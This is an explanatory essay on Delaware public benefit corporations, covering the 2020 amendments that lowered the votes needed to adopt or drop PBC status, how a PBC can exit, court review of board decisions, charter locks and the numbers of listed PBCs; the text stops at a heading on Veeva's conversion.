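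Until August 2022, a conversion under section 266 needed the consent of every stockholder, including those with nonvoting shares. The legislature had chosen unanimity partly to avoid deciding whether appraisal should apply, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2022 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2022). The Delaware General Assembly then required only a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, but added appraisal rights, subject to the market-out exception. Its 2020 amendments for PBCs, by contrast, had lowered the required vote and removed appraisal rights. Richards, Layton & Finger expected the new right to deter many private companies from converting because of the cash they might have to pay.

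The legislature made a similar tradeoff in 2023 for Delaware corporations that move abroad under section 390, replacing a unanimous vote with a majority vote and adding appraisal rights (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2023). The changes described in *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026) did not affect appraisal rights.

These rules matter when a PBC gives up its status by leaving Delaware. If a private PBC converts into a conventional Nevada corporation, a majority can approve the move, but stockholders who do not vote for it can demand appraisal. Stockholders of a listed PBC would not have that right, because they would receive stock in the resulting corporation. If the listed PBC became a limited liability company instead, they could demand appraisal, because they would have to accept something other than stock.

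## Why Delaware made the change

The Delaware General Assembly gave no official reason for making it easier to become, or stop being, a PBC. The lawyers and advocates who welcomed the 2020 amendments mostly wanted more corporations to become PBCs. They said much less about why PBCs should be able to give up that status more easily. Within three months, two law professors argued that the change had made PBCs' social commitment less reliable.

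### How House Bill 341 became law

The Delaware State Bar Association proposed the amendments, according to corporate lawyer Micheletti's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Delaware amends the DGCL most years, usually around July. The bill's sponsors, nine Democrats and three Republicans, introduced it in the House on 5 June 2020, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

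The House passed the bill 40 to 1 on 18 June, and the Senate passed it 21 to 0 on 23 June. Both chambers suspended their rules to pass it. Governor John Carney signed it on 16 July. The bill history at Plural Policy lists these totals but includes no debate and no explanation for the single vote against.

The lopsided votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought of PBCs, because the same bill contained urgent pandemic measures and only three of its 24 sections dealt mainly with PBCs. In spring 2020, companies that had called in-person annual meetings needed to postpone them or move them online, and many were unsure whether they had to mail new notices. Others had announced dividends but wanted to keep the cash. The bill let boards postpone meetings and delay some dividend payments during an emergency, and it applied these rules retroactively from 1 January.

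The synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) gives reasons for some of the bill's minor changes, such as matching the current practice of the Secretary of State's office, but describes only the effects of the changes to PBC votes and appraisal rights. The governor signed a companion bill on limited liability companies (LLCs) the same day. The summary of that bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), describes it as part of a regular effort to keep the LLC law current and "maintain its national preeminence". Legislators may have had the same aim for the DGCL. Goodwin concluded that the PBC changes strengthened Delaware's reputation as a state that welcomes benefit corporations.

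The bill's other PBC provisions also suggest why Delaware made the change. The DGCL protects a director's balancing decision only if the director is disinterested. Many directors own stock in their companies, so a stockholder could have argued that they were biased toward profit. Under the 2020 amendments, owning stock creates a conflict only if it would also create one at a conventional corporation.

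The amendments also gave directors more protection from personal liability. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to meet the balancing requirement no longer counts as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on damages and legal costs. Before 2020, directors had this protection only if the PBC's charter included it. The bill also made clear that anyone bringing any kind of suit to enforce the balancing requirement must own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private PBC worth $500 million, 2% would be $10 million.

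These provisions reduced the risks of serving on a PBC's board, so they probably made corporate boards more willing to propose converting to a PBC. They also made it harder to hold a PBC to its stated public benefit.

### The case for using the default vote

Richards, Layton & Finger published the fullest explanation of the PBC changes on 16 June, two days before the House vote. The firm wrote that the hurdles were originally meant to protect stockholders. After a few years of experience with PBCs, and as interest in sustainability grew, people began to question whether stockholders still needed that protection. The DGCL generally lets companies choose their governance rules, but appraisal rights were keeping private companies from becoming PBCs. On this view, the default vote should apply, as it does to most other charter amendments, and a company that wants a higher vote can require one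 in its charter.

Investors had shown that they would put money into PBCs. Delaware had 1,194 PBCs in January 2018, according to Stuhlmiller and Salem's *Elimination of Statutory Barriers May Lead to New Wave* (2021). A study quoted in The Shareholder Commons' June 2020 newsletter, *Working Together to Protect Our Common Resources*, found that venture capital funds had invested more than $2.5 billion in 295 PBCs.

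But someone who invests in a PBC can learn about its status before buying the stock. The old entry rules protected people who had invested in a conventional corporation before other stockholders voted to convert it. There was much less experience with such conversions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote the day after the signing that it knew of no publicly traded Delaware corporation that had converted since 2015. Courts had hardly tested the form either. The notes to a podcast interview, Epstein's *Frederick Alexander*, mention only one case involving a benefit corporation, which was filed in Virginia and settled quickly.

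The argument that appraisal discouraged companies from converting rests on lawyers' knowledge of their clients. Freshfields' *New DGCL amendments and market developments continue to shift balance* called both the two-thirds vote and appraisal "a deterrent to conversion". A summary on JD Supra concluded only that appraisal "may have deterred some conversions". None of the firms, including Richards, Layton & Finger, counted the companies that had considered becoming PBCs and given up.

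The record of listed companies suggests that appraisal was not the only obstacle to becoming a PBC. They had not faced appraisal for such charter amendments since 2015, yet Wilson Sonsini knew of none that had converted. The two-thirds vote may have been too hard to win, or few boards may have been interested. The comparison is rough, and removing appraisal could still have helped private companies.

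The argument that companies should choose their own rules is the most general of these, and it applies to leaving PBC status as well as entering it. A majority of the stock can usually approve a merger that ends a company's independence, so requiring two-thirds to change its stated purpose may seem odd. However, letting companies choose does not determine what the default should be. The General Assembly could have kept a two-thirds default and let each company's charter lower it to a majority. Companies would have had the same choice, and a PBC whose founders had never considered the question would have kept the stronger protection.

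### The debate over corporate purpose

The bill came during an argument about whom large companies should serve. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, dropped its support for shareholder primacy, the view that a corporation exists mainly to benefit its stockholders. *Pitching the Big Tent of Corporate Citizenship* recounts that the chief executives of 181 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Walmart, signed a statement committing to lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders". Stakeholders include employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as stockholders. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one".

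The statement did not change the signatories' legal duties, and supporters of benefit corporations saw a chance to promote the form. SOCAP Global's *The Business Roundtable CEOs Have Spoken. Here’s How They Can Act* (2019) described becoming a benefit corporation as the most rigorous way for these companies to keep their word.

In *Purpose With Meaning*, Eccles, Strine and Youmans (2020) made the legal case for converting to a PBC in May 2020, a few weeks before the bill was introduced. Strine had been chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. They wrote that directors in most states may consider workers and communities but rarely do, because they answer only to stockholders. A PBC's directors must consider those groups. The difference is greatest when a company is for sale. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon*, a conventional corporation's board must then seek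 the best price for stockholders, while a PBC's board can turn down the highest bidder to protect employees or customers. Eccles, Strine and Youmans urged the Business Roundtable and large investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard to support conversions.

Frederick Alexander, the subject of the podcast interview, was another prominent advocate. He practiced corporate law in Delaware for 26 years, became B Lab's head of legal policy in 2015, and founded The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit, in 2019. In its June 2020 newsletter, The Shareholder Commons complained that none of the Business Roundtable signatories had changed its legal form. It called the passage of the Delaware bill perhaps the month's most important news because the bill removed "artificial barriers" to becoming a PBC, but did not mention that the bill also made it easier to give up PBC status.

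There is only weak evidence that the Business Roundtable statement led to the bill. Wilson Sonsini mentioned the statement, the pandemic and protests over racial inequality as reasons companies might want PBC status, not as causes of the legislation. Richards, Layton & Finger traced its main argument to the 2015 amendments, four years before the statement, and described the 2020 bill as continuing the same trend. In *Restoration* (2020), former chief justice Strine argued that advocates and scholars had criticized shareholder primacy for decades before business leaders joined them. The statement may have made the bill more timely, but the effort to lower the hurdles was already under way.

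Some of the same advocates thought voluntary conversion would never be enough. Two months after the governor signed the bill, Mayer, Strine and Winter (2020) wrote in *50 years later, Milton Friedman's shareholder doctrine is dead* that companies with a few like-minded owners could become PBCs fairly easily, but winning over thousands of dispersed investors was much harder. They wanted the law to require every corporation with more than $1 billion in revenue to become a PBC. They did not mention Delaware's new voting rule, under which a large listed company still needed the support of a majority of its outstanding stock to convert.

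B Lab's *Can We Restore Trust in Capitalism with Benefit Governance?* says that B Lab and The Shareholder Commons also called for a mandate. Alexander worried that companies cannot solve shared problems such as pollution if only some have a duty to try and the others can profit by ignoring the harm. A mandate would also have made the exit vote irrelevant for the companies it covered, since their stockholders could not have voted to drop a legally required status.

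### Reasons for making it easier to leave

Most of the published reasons do not apply to a PBC that wants to become a conventional corporation. Such a company never owed its stockholders special appraisal payments, and leaving PBC status frees its directors from the balancing requirement. Zeberkiewicz (2020), in *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*, summed up this part of the bill as "reducing the statutory hurdles to become a public benefit corporation". In a 2021 retrospective, Stuhlmiller and Salem also described the lower vote only as a way to become a PBC.

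Littenberg and colleagues came closest to giving a reason for easier exits. They wrote in August 2020 that many investors in growing companies had pushed PBCs to become conventional corporations before they would invest, and that the amendments would ease some of these investors' concerns. They did not say which changes would help. The new protections for directors might have mattered to investors who expected board seats, but the lower vote required for exit seems at least as relevant.

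Their account suggests a broader argument that companies will adopt PBC status more readily if they know they can drop it. This is most plausible for new companies. They can become PBCs in their original charters without a special vote, so the vote required to leave matters more to their founders.

Suppose a founder sets up a PBC in 2018 and later sells 40% of its voting stock to employees and investors who care about its mission. A new investor then offers $50 million on the condition that the company give up its PBC status. Under the two-thirds rule, the holders of the 40% could block the change, and the company would lose the money. A founder who foresaw this might have chosen a conventional corporation from the start. Under the majority rule, the founder's 60% is enough once the board has proposed the amendment, so starting as a PBC is less risky.

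A founder who expected to keep more than two-thirds of the votes would not have worried about the old exit rule, because they could have left under either rule. The easier exit also gives investors more reason to demand one. In 2018, an investor who knew the employees would block an exit might have accepted the company's PBC status to make the deal. Since July 2020, the same investor has had more reason to insist on an exit, because the founder can get it approved. Easier exits could therefore lead more companies to become PBCs but fewer to remain PBCs when money is at stake.

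Later growth in the number of PBCs cannot show which effect is larger, because the same bill made several other changes that encouraged companies to become PBCs, and any of them could have caused an increase.

The General Assembly could also have lowered only the vote to join. A majority could then have made a company a PBC, but reversing the decision would have taken two-thirds. One objection is that a narrow majority could bind the company to a status that a later, larger majority could not end, though Delaware already allows something similar when a majority adds a supermajority requirement to the charter. The legislature was therefore free to treat joining and leaving differently, as it had from 2013 to 2015.

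### What an easily dropped commitment is worth

An employee might accept a lower salary at a PBC because of its mission, or a farmer might invest in new equipment to meet its animal welfare standards. They have less reason to do so if the company can easily drop the mission. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon made this objection to the amendments in October 2020, arguing that a majority of stockholders could now abandon a PBC's purpose at the expense of everyone who had trusted it, including the minority stockholders. They wrote that the commitment "proves illusory" for these people.

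Fisch and Davidoff Solomon criticized more than the exit vote, concluding that stockholders control a PBC in much the same way as they control a conventional corporation. Employees and customers cannot vote on a PBC's directors, mergers or charter, and they cannot sue to enforce its purpose, even if the charter names them as its intended beneficiaries. A listed PBC also faces pressure from the stock market, because share prices depend largely on expected earnings, executives are often paid partly in stock, and a low price can attract a buyer who plans to run the company for profit.

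They cited Etsy, an online marketplace, as a warning. Etsy went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp and said it intended to become a PBC. After disappointing results, investors pressed for changes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company laid off 8% of its staff and later gave up its B Corp certification.

Etsy never became a PBC, so its history cannot show whether a two-thirds vote would have protected its mission. But Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut staff, major changes that required no vote on its legal form. A PBC's board could do the same, as long as it considered the interests involved and made a defensible decision.

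One reply to the objection is that the old exit rule protected a PBC's charter and its directors' legal duties, but not its everyday conduct. If those duties were already weak, stockholders and employees lost little when the duties became easier to remove. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's own evidence gives this reply some support. Of the 13 PBC charters they examined, only MPower Financing's had a purpose that seemed objectively measurable, which was to lend to students from low-income backgrounds. A promise to bring customers joy, for example, is hard to enforce under any voting rule. But the reply is much weaker for a company like MPower, because removing its specific promise would be a real loss to the students it serves.

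Fisch and Davidoff Solomon still see some value in the form. Founders and investors can use it to agree on a mission in advance and put it in writing, and a company can use it to signal that it has goals beyond profit. The 2020 amendments probably weakened that signal. A company no longer needs a supermajority vote to become a PBC, and a private company no longer has to risk appraisal claims, so employees and customers can infer less from the decision about how committed the stockholders are.

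B Lab takes a more favorable view. *Delaware*, its guide for companies seeking certification, calls PBC status "the best way" to maintain a company's values over time. That may be true compared with certification alone, which a company can give up without amending its charter. But the claim is harder to defend for a company whose stockholders have no strong interest in the mission.

Supporters of the amendments can also answer that a company is free to protect its mission more strongly. Its charter can require a higher vote to leave public benefit corporation status. Or, as Freshfields suggests, the company can give its early stockholders shares with extra votes before it lists on an exchange, though these protect the mission only while their holders support it.

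Fisch and Davidoff Solomon proposed other remedies. They wanted PBCs to adopt specific, measurable purposes. They also discussed making it easier for small stockholders to sue, giving employees or other stakeholders votes or board seats, and having a public agency enforce a PBC's purpose. They suggested that courts treat the decision to leave PBC status like the sale of a company. The board would have to decide that leaving was in the company's best interests, which at a PBC include its stated public benefit, and a court could review that decision.

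Under this proposal, a board could refuse to propose an exit that would enrich a majority of stockholders but harm the public. This would give employees and customers some indirect protection without bringing back the two-thirds vote. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon acknowledged that the idea needed more study. It would also depend on directors willing to resist the stockholders who elect them.

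## What a PBC must still do to give up its status

A PBC becomes a conventional corporation by deleting its stated public benefit from its charter, which takes a board resolution, a stockholder vote and a filing with the state. A willing board and one majority stockholder can complete all three steps in a day. If the charter requires a higher vote or a particular holder's consent, they may be unable to make the change.

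### From board resolution to filing

Suppose the PBC that makes water filters has nine directors and 120 million shares with one vote each. An investor offers it $50 million if it gives up its PBC status. The board would start by drafting a charter amendment that removes the public benefit and the heading's statement that the company is a PBC. If the company's name includes "PBC", the board can usually change the name without a stockholder vote, but removing the public benefit requires one.

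The directors then adopt a resolution proposing the amendment. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, five of the nine directors are a quorum and a majority of those present can act, so three votes could be enough. The board cannot delegate this step to a committee, because section 141(c) of the DGCL bars committees of companies formed since July 1996 from recommending to stockholders matters on which the statute requires their vote. A committee can still study the question and advise the other directors.

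The notice of the stockholder meeting must contain the amendment or a brief summary of it. Like every notice of a PBC's stockholder meeting, it must also include a statement that the company is a PBC. The DGCL does not require the board to explain in the notice why it wants to give up PBC status or how the change might affect groups such as rural customers.

If holders of just over 60 million shares vote in favor, the company files a certificate of amendment with the Secretary of State and stops being a PBC when the certificate takes effect. The directors can still abandon the amendment after the vote if their resolution reserved that power, as section 242(c) of the Delaware Code allows. They might do so if the investor withdrew the offer. No state agency reviews the decision or checks how well the company served its public benefit.

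### How stockholders can get past the board

Stockholders cannot amend the charter over the board's objection, even if they own every share. They can replace the board, though how quickly depends on the charter.

A founder with 55% of the votes could usually remove all nine directors and elect new ones by written consent, wait for them to adopt the resolution, and then approve the amendment by a second written consent.

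A staggered board, with directors divided into three groups and one group elected each year, would slow the founder down. Stockholders can remove directors on such a board early only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The founder would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the nine directors.

The charter can also let one class of stock elect certain directors, and only that class can remove them without cause. A foundation whose shares elect five of the nine directors could keep the board from proposing to give up PBC status, even if it owned only a small part of the company.

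The company remains a PBC until the amendment takes effect, so the balancing requirement applies to new directors as soon as they join the board. Section 365(a) makes no exception for a decision to give up PBC status. Directors whom the founder chose because they favor giving it up must therefore still weigh that decision against the stated public benefit and the interests of the people it would affect.

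### How a court would review the board's decision

No court appears to have ruled on a board's choice to give up PBC status. The closest guide is *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, which the Court of Chancery decided on 29 July 2026. It was the court's first decision on PBCs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

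The case involved MPower Financing, the student lender whose measurable purpose Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had singled out in 2020. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and risked breaking the terms of its loans. It accepted a $20 million rescue from its two largest lenders, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, which represented one of the lenders. The deal raised the lenders' combined stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors had approved it after hiring its own advisers and checking for other offers.

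Other stockholders sued the committee members, arguing that *Revlon* required them to seek the best price, but the court rejected that argument. As Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains, the court separated the standard of conduct (what directors must try to do) from the standard of review (the test a judge applies afterward). A duty to maximize the price is incompatible with a duty to balance three interests, so *Revlon* does not set the standard of conduct for a PBC's directors.

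The court raised "PBC enhanced scrutiny" as a possible standard of review, under which a judge would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a reasonable range. It did not need to decide whether that standard applied, because section 365(b) already protected the committee's informed and disinterested decision. The stockholders had conceded that the committee members were disinterested, and they complained only about the search for a better price, not how the committee had treated the other interests. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, concluded that section 365(b) works like the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess honest and informed business decisions.

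A stockholder trying to stop an exit would probably argue that the board had cared too much about money and too little about the public benefit, the opposite of the MPower plaintiffs' complaint. *Drakes Landing* did not address that argument, but section 365(b) would apply to it in the same way. The stockholder would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was beyond reason.

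A challenge would have the best chance against a board that had never considered the public benefit, because its directors could hardly be called informed about a question they were required to weigh. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC directors to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to record their discussion in the minutes. If the water filter company's directors had read a report on rural customers and concluded that the $50 million would do more good than harm, a court would be unlikely to overrule them.

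### Conflicts of interest and personal liability

Under section 365(c), owning stock does not normally give a director a conflict of interest. If an exit raised the share price, a director who owned 2% of the water filter company would gain in the same way as every other stockholder and would normally count as disinterested. A director who would receive a $1 million bonus if the investment closed would probably not count as disinterested, because the other stockholders would not share the bonus.

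Section 365(c) also makes it hard to win damages. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest normally counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith. If the charter has this usual protection, such directors would owe no damages for ignoring the public benefit, and the company could more easily cover their legal costs.

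That leaves a court order as the main remedy. A stockholder who objects to an exit would do best to sue before the company files its certificate of amendment, while a judge can still block the change rather than have to undo it.

### When a controlling stockholder benefits

A controlling stockholder may gain something that other stockholders do not when a company gives up PBC status. Section 144 of the DGCL sets out how a company can protect such a transaction from lawsuits. The governor signed the current version on 25 March 2025, according to LegiScan's *DE SB21* (2025).

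Under section 144, a controlling stockholder is someone who has a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. Someone with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if that stake and a management role together give them as much power as a majority stockholder. The special rules apply to deals between the company and the controlling stockholder, and to any transaction that gives that stockholder a benefit "not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally".

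Many exits would not qualify for stricter review. If the founder of the water filter company holds 66 million of its 120 million shares and an exit simply makes all the shares more valuable, the founder gains the same amount per share as everyone else, and a court would probably apply only the lenient test in section 365(b). That would change if the investor also agreed to buy 10 million of the founder's shares at twice the price offered to anyone else.

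In that case, the company could protect the exit in any of three ways:

- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, approves or recommends it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- The company makes the deal conditional on a vote of the disinterested stockholders, and a majority of the votes they cast are in favor.
- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

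Before 2025, Delaware courts generally deferred to such a deal only if the company had used both the committee and the stockholder vote. Now either is enough. Meeting the conditions protects directors and controlling stockholders from court orders as well as damages (Skadden, 2026).

The stockholder vote is also easier to win because section 144 counts only votes cast. The water filter company's other stockholders hold 54 million shares. If disinterested holders of 30 million of these shares vote, just over 15 million votes in favor would satisfy the condition. The founder's 66 million shares would supply the separate majority needed to amend the charter. If the company used a committee instead, it would need no support from the other stockholders.

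In *Drakes Landing*, the court remarked that it would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee under section 144 even if section 365(b) had not applied. A PBC's directors are therefore protected by both section 365(b), which was written for PBCs, and section 144, which covers every Delaware corporation.

### Who can sue

The minimum stake that section 367 requires for a balancing suit affects private and listed companies very differently. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed PBC, $2 million worth if that is less. They must own the shares on the day they sue, but several stockholders can combine theirs to reach the minimum.

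| PBC | Value of 2% of the stock | Minimum stake needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Private, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Private, worth $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Listed, worth $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |

The $2 million figure applies to any listed PBC worth more than $100 million. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about one ten-thousandth of 1% of its value, so many wealthy individuals and almost any pension fund could qualify. Going public can therefore make a large PBC much easier to sue, although it doesn't make the suit easier to win.

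Stockholders who can sue to stop a company from giving up PBC status may not want to. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out that a listed company's larger stockholders are mostly institutions with duties to their own investors. A pension fund that expects the change to raise the share price has little reason to pay lawyers to prevent it.

Section 367's stock ownership threshold of 2% or $2 million applies only to suits to enforce the balancing requirement. It should not apply to a stockholder who claims that the company miscounted the votes or ignored a higher vote required by its charter.

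Rural families who depend on the water filter company, or students who hope to borrow from MPower, would have no claim under the PBC rules if those companies dropped their purpose, unless they owned enough stock. The Delaware Constitution lets the state's Attorney General seek to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but a company that amended its charter lawfully would be an unlikely target.

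### How charter locks work

Because these suits are hard to win, a charter provision restricting exit from PBC status is usually the stronger protection. It can block an exit without a judge having to decide whether leaving is wise.

Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a larger vote than the DGCL does, whether of the stock, a class of stock or the directors. The water filter company's founders could require approval from two-thirds of the outstanding stock to delete or change the stated public benefit. An exit would then need 80 million votes instead of just over 60 million. They could also require seven of the nine directors to agree before the stockholders voted.

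Under Section 242(b)(4), removing the two-thirds rule would also take 80 million votes. Otherwise, a majority could delete the rule first and then delete the public benefit. This protection applies even if the charter does not mention it.

A lock can instead depend on one stockholder's consent. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, allows a company to create a class of stock with special voting powers. The water filter company could issue a single share of a new class to a clean-water charity and require that share's approval for any change to the public benefit. Under section 242(b)(2), an amendment that harmed the class's special rights would need the class's approval, so the other stockholders could not remove the charity's power on their own. The charity would not need to invest much or own a large part of the company.

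A two-thirds vote requirement protects PBC status only as long as enough stockholders care about the mission, and new shares can dilute their votes. Suppose mission-minded holders own 42 million of a company's 120 million shares, or 35%, which is enough to block an exit. If the company sells 30 million new shares to an investor who wants to give up PBC status, their stake falls to 28%, and the other holders can reach two-thirds without them. MPower's two lenders gained a far larger stake than that investor would, in a single financing. If their shares carry ordinary votes, they can now meet a two-thirds requirement by themselves.

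New shares of common stock would not weaken the charity's consent right. But the protection that right offers depends on the charity's judgment and independence. Its trustees might consent to the company giving up PBC status in return for a large donation, or sell the share to someone less committed if the charter does not restrict transfers.

A company may be able to avoid a lock that mentions only charter amendments by merging, because mergers have their own voting rule. Under Section 266(k), if a corporation was formed before August 2022, a charter provision that restricts mergers generally also restricts conversions into other types of company. A newer corporation's charter has to mention conversions to restrict them. A thorough lock would cover amendments, mergers, conversions and sales of the business, and restrict changes to the class that holds the consent right.

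A company that skips a required vote cannot rely on the protections for controlling stockholders. Section 144 expressly preserves suits claiming that a transaction did not comply with the charter. A stockholder could therefore ask a court to block an exit that won 70 million votes when the charter required 80 million, even if a committee of disinterested directors approved it.

### Who can remove each protection

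The statutory two-thirds vote protected every PBC, including those whose founders had never thought about exits, but founders and stockholders could not stop the legislature from removing it from the DGCL. A vote requirement in a company's charter protects only that company, and it can normally be removed by the people whose votes it requires.

| Protection | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Higher vote required by the DGCL | The General Assembly, by passing a new law |
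| Higher vote required by the charter | The board and stockholders with that higher vote |
| Consent of a class of stock | The board, the stockholders and the holders of that class |
| Ordinary charter promise with no lock | The board and a majority of the outstanding stock |

The Delaware Constitution requires a vote of two-thirds of all the members elected to each house to pass a general incorporation law, as the opening words of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) state. A change to the DGCL therefore needs at least 28 of the 41 representatives and 14 of the 21 senators. The vote on the 2020 bill, which removed the two-thirds vote for PBCs, easily exceeded both thresholds.

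Charter provisions that require a higher vote to give up PBC status survived the 2020 repeal, but the General Assembly could still limit them. They depend on sections 102(b)(4) and 242(b)(4) of the DGCL, which it can amend for existing companies as well as new ones.

Delaware's legislature recently changed how some existing charter terms operate. Since 1 August 2026, section 242(d) has provided that a common type of charter provision on share increases does not count as requiring a higher vote unless it meets certain conditions. That law resolved a doubt about provisions that companies had mostly written for another purpose. Overriding a clear promise to keep a public benefit would be a much bigger step and would undermine the freedom Delaware gives companies to choose their governance rules. A clearly worded charter lock is therefore safer for a PBC's founders than a rule in the DGCL, but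 it is not permanent.

### Other ways to end a public benefit

A PBC can give up its status most simply by amending its charter, but it can reach a similar result in several other ways. Most of these require approval by a majority of the outstanding stock, and some require no stockholder vote.

When a buyer pays cash for all of a PBC's shares in a merger, the merger agreement no longer has to set out the surviving company's charter, because Section 268 of the Delaware Code lets the buyer's side write that charter separately. The PBC's stockholders might therefore approve a sale without voting on whether the public benefit will continue.

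The buyer of a listed PBC can also make an offer directly to its stockholders. If the buyer ends up with enough shares to approve a merger, section 251(h) lets it complete the merger without a stockholder meeting, but the PBC's board must still have agreed to the merger. If the charter requires a higher vote for mergers, the buyer must obtain at least that percentage of the shares.

A parent company that owns at least 90% of each class of a PBC's voting stock can merge the PBC into itself without approval from the PBC's directors or other stockholders. Section 267 gives this power to partnerships, limited liability companies and similar businesses, and Section 253 has a comparable rule for corporate parents. The other stockholders can still seek appraisal.

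An asset sale transfers a PBC's business without changing the PBC's status. The water filter company could sell its factories, patents and brand to a conventional corporation. It would still be a PBC with a duty to promote rural access to safe water, but it would hold the sale proceeds instead of a business, and the buyer would have no such duty. Under section 271, selling all or substantially all of a company's assets needs the approval of the board and a majority of the outstanding stock. The old two-thirds rule applied to charter amendments and certain mergers but not to asset sales, so these sales needed only a majority stockholder vote even before 2020.

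A PBC can also convert into another kind of company, or into a corporation of another state. According to JD Supra, a conversion has needed only a majority vote since August 2022, the same as a merger. A private PBC that only wants to drop its public benefit would usually do better to amend its charter, because a conversion can trigger appraisal rights.

The 2020 bill also loosened the rules for holding-company reorganizations under section 251(g), in which a board can place a new parent company above the existing one without a stockholder vote. The stockholders exchange their shares for identical shares in the parent, and the old company becomes the parent's wholly owned subsidiary.

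The parent's charter must match the old company's in almost every respect, so the parent of a PBC must also be a PBC with the same stated public benefit. The subsidiary's charter also had to match until the 2020 bill removed that requirement. Richards, Layton & Finger explained that provisions written for a public company often made little sense in a wholly owned subsidiary and were hard to copy into the governing agreement of a limited liability company.

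A PBC's board can therefore use a reorganization to put the business into a subsidiary that has no stated public benefit. This is only a partial exit, because the parent's directors must still balance the three interests in managing the group, and the subsidiary's governing documents must give the parent's stockholders a vote on any later step that would have needed one before the reorganization, such as selling the whole business. But the public benefit would be stated only in the parent's charter, one level above the people running the business. A founder who wanted to prevent this could write a stockholder vote on such reorganizations into the charter, because section 251(g) removes the vote only if the charter doesn't expressly require one.

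### When the stated public benefit is vague

A company may have little reason to use any of these routes if its stated public benefit requires almost nothing of it. Lemonade's stated purpose included becoming the world's "most loved insurance company". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon asked whether this meant loved by customers, employees or stockholders, since the charter did not specify. Lemonade donated about $631,000 to charity in 2019, or 1% of its revenue, and giving more or less would not clearly have broken its promise.

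Ripple Foods, which makes milk alternatives, promised a material positive impact on society and the environment, measured against an outside standard. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon pointed out that this promise does not settle whether the company may use packaging that is safer for customers but worse for the environment. A board with this much discretion can usually change the company's business without changing its charter.

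The reporting duty is not much of a burden either. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite an early study in which only 8% to 10% of benefit corporations complied with their states' reporting rules, and later work that mostly found compliance rates well below 20%. These figures come from several states, some with stricter rules than Delaware's, but they suggest that few companies would give up PBC status just to avoid reporting.

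Giving up PBC status would change directors' duties even if the company's stated purpose was vague. A conventional corporation's directors can consider workers or customers only as far as this helps stockholders financially, as Cooley (2026) explains. Suppose one buyer offers $600 million for the water filter company, and another offers $550 million and promises to keep the factory open. As a PBC, the company could accept the lower bid. If it had already become a conventional corporation and the sale would transfer control, its board would have to seek the best price.

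*Drakes Landing* may therefore give profit-minded stockholders a new reason to leave PBC status before a sale. Directors may be less eager to leave, because they would lose the protection of section 365(b) when choosing between bids.

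## Which companies have adopted or dropped PBC status since 2020

The number of listed PBCs has grown severalfold since the 2020 amendments, and few exits are known. It is unclear whether the lower vote requirement caused either result. Stockholders voted to make Veeva Systems a PBC in 2021 and to end Allbirds' PBC status in 2026. At least 85% of all outstanding votes favored each proposal, so both would also have passed under the old two-thirds rule.

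### How many companies are PBCs

Laureate Education, Lemonade and Vital Farms were the only three listed PBCs in October 2020. Laureate had been the first, going public on 1 February 2017. By August 2021, a list by Faegre Drinker (2021) also included Veeva, Coursera, AppHarvest, Zymergen, Amalgamated Financial, Broadway Financial and Sustainable Development Acquisition I, a shell company that had raised money to buy a private business.

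Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, searched securities filings and found 19 PBCs that had been listed at some point before the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. About 16 of them must have become listed PBCs after October 2020. Some of the 19 had left the stock market by the end of 2023.

Much of this growth came during a boom in new listings. The United States had 1,035 initial public offerings in 2021 and 154 in 2023, and Dammann notes that growth in listed PBCs also slowed.

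Nobody knows how many private PBCs there are, because states do not separate them from conventional corporations in their published statistics. The last government figures date from April 2015, when the country had at least 2,144. Those figures and the January 2018 estimate for Delaware predate the 2020 amendments, so they cannot show whether private companies responded. This gap matters because private companies had the most to gain from the end of appraisal rights.

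### Veeva's conversion

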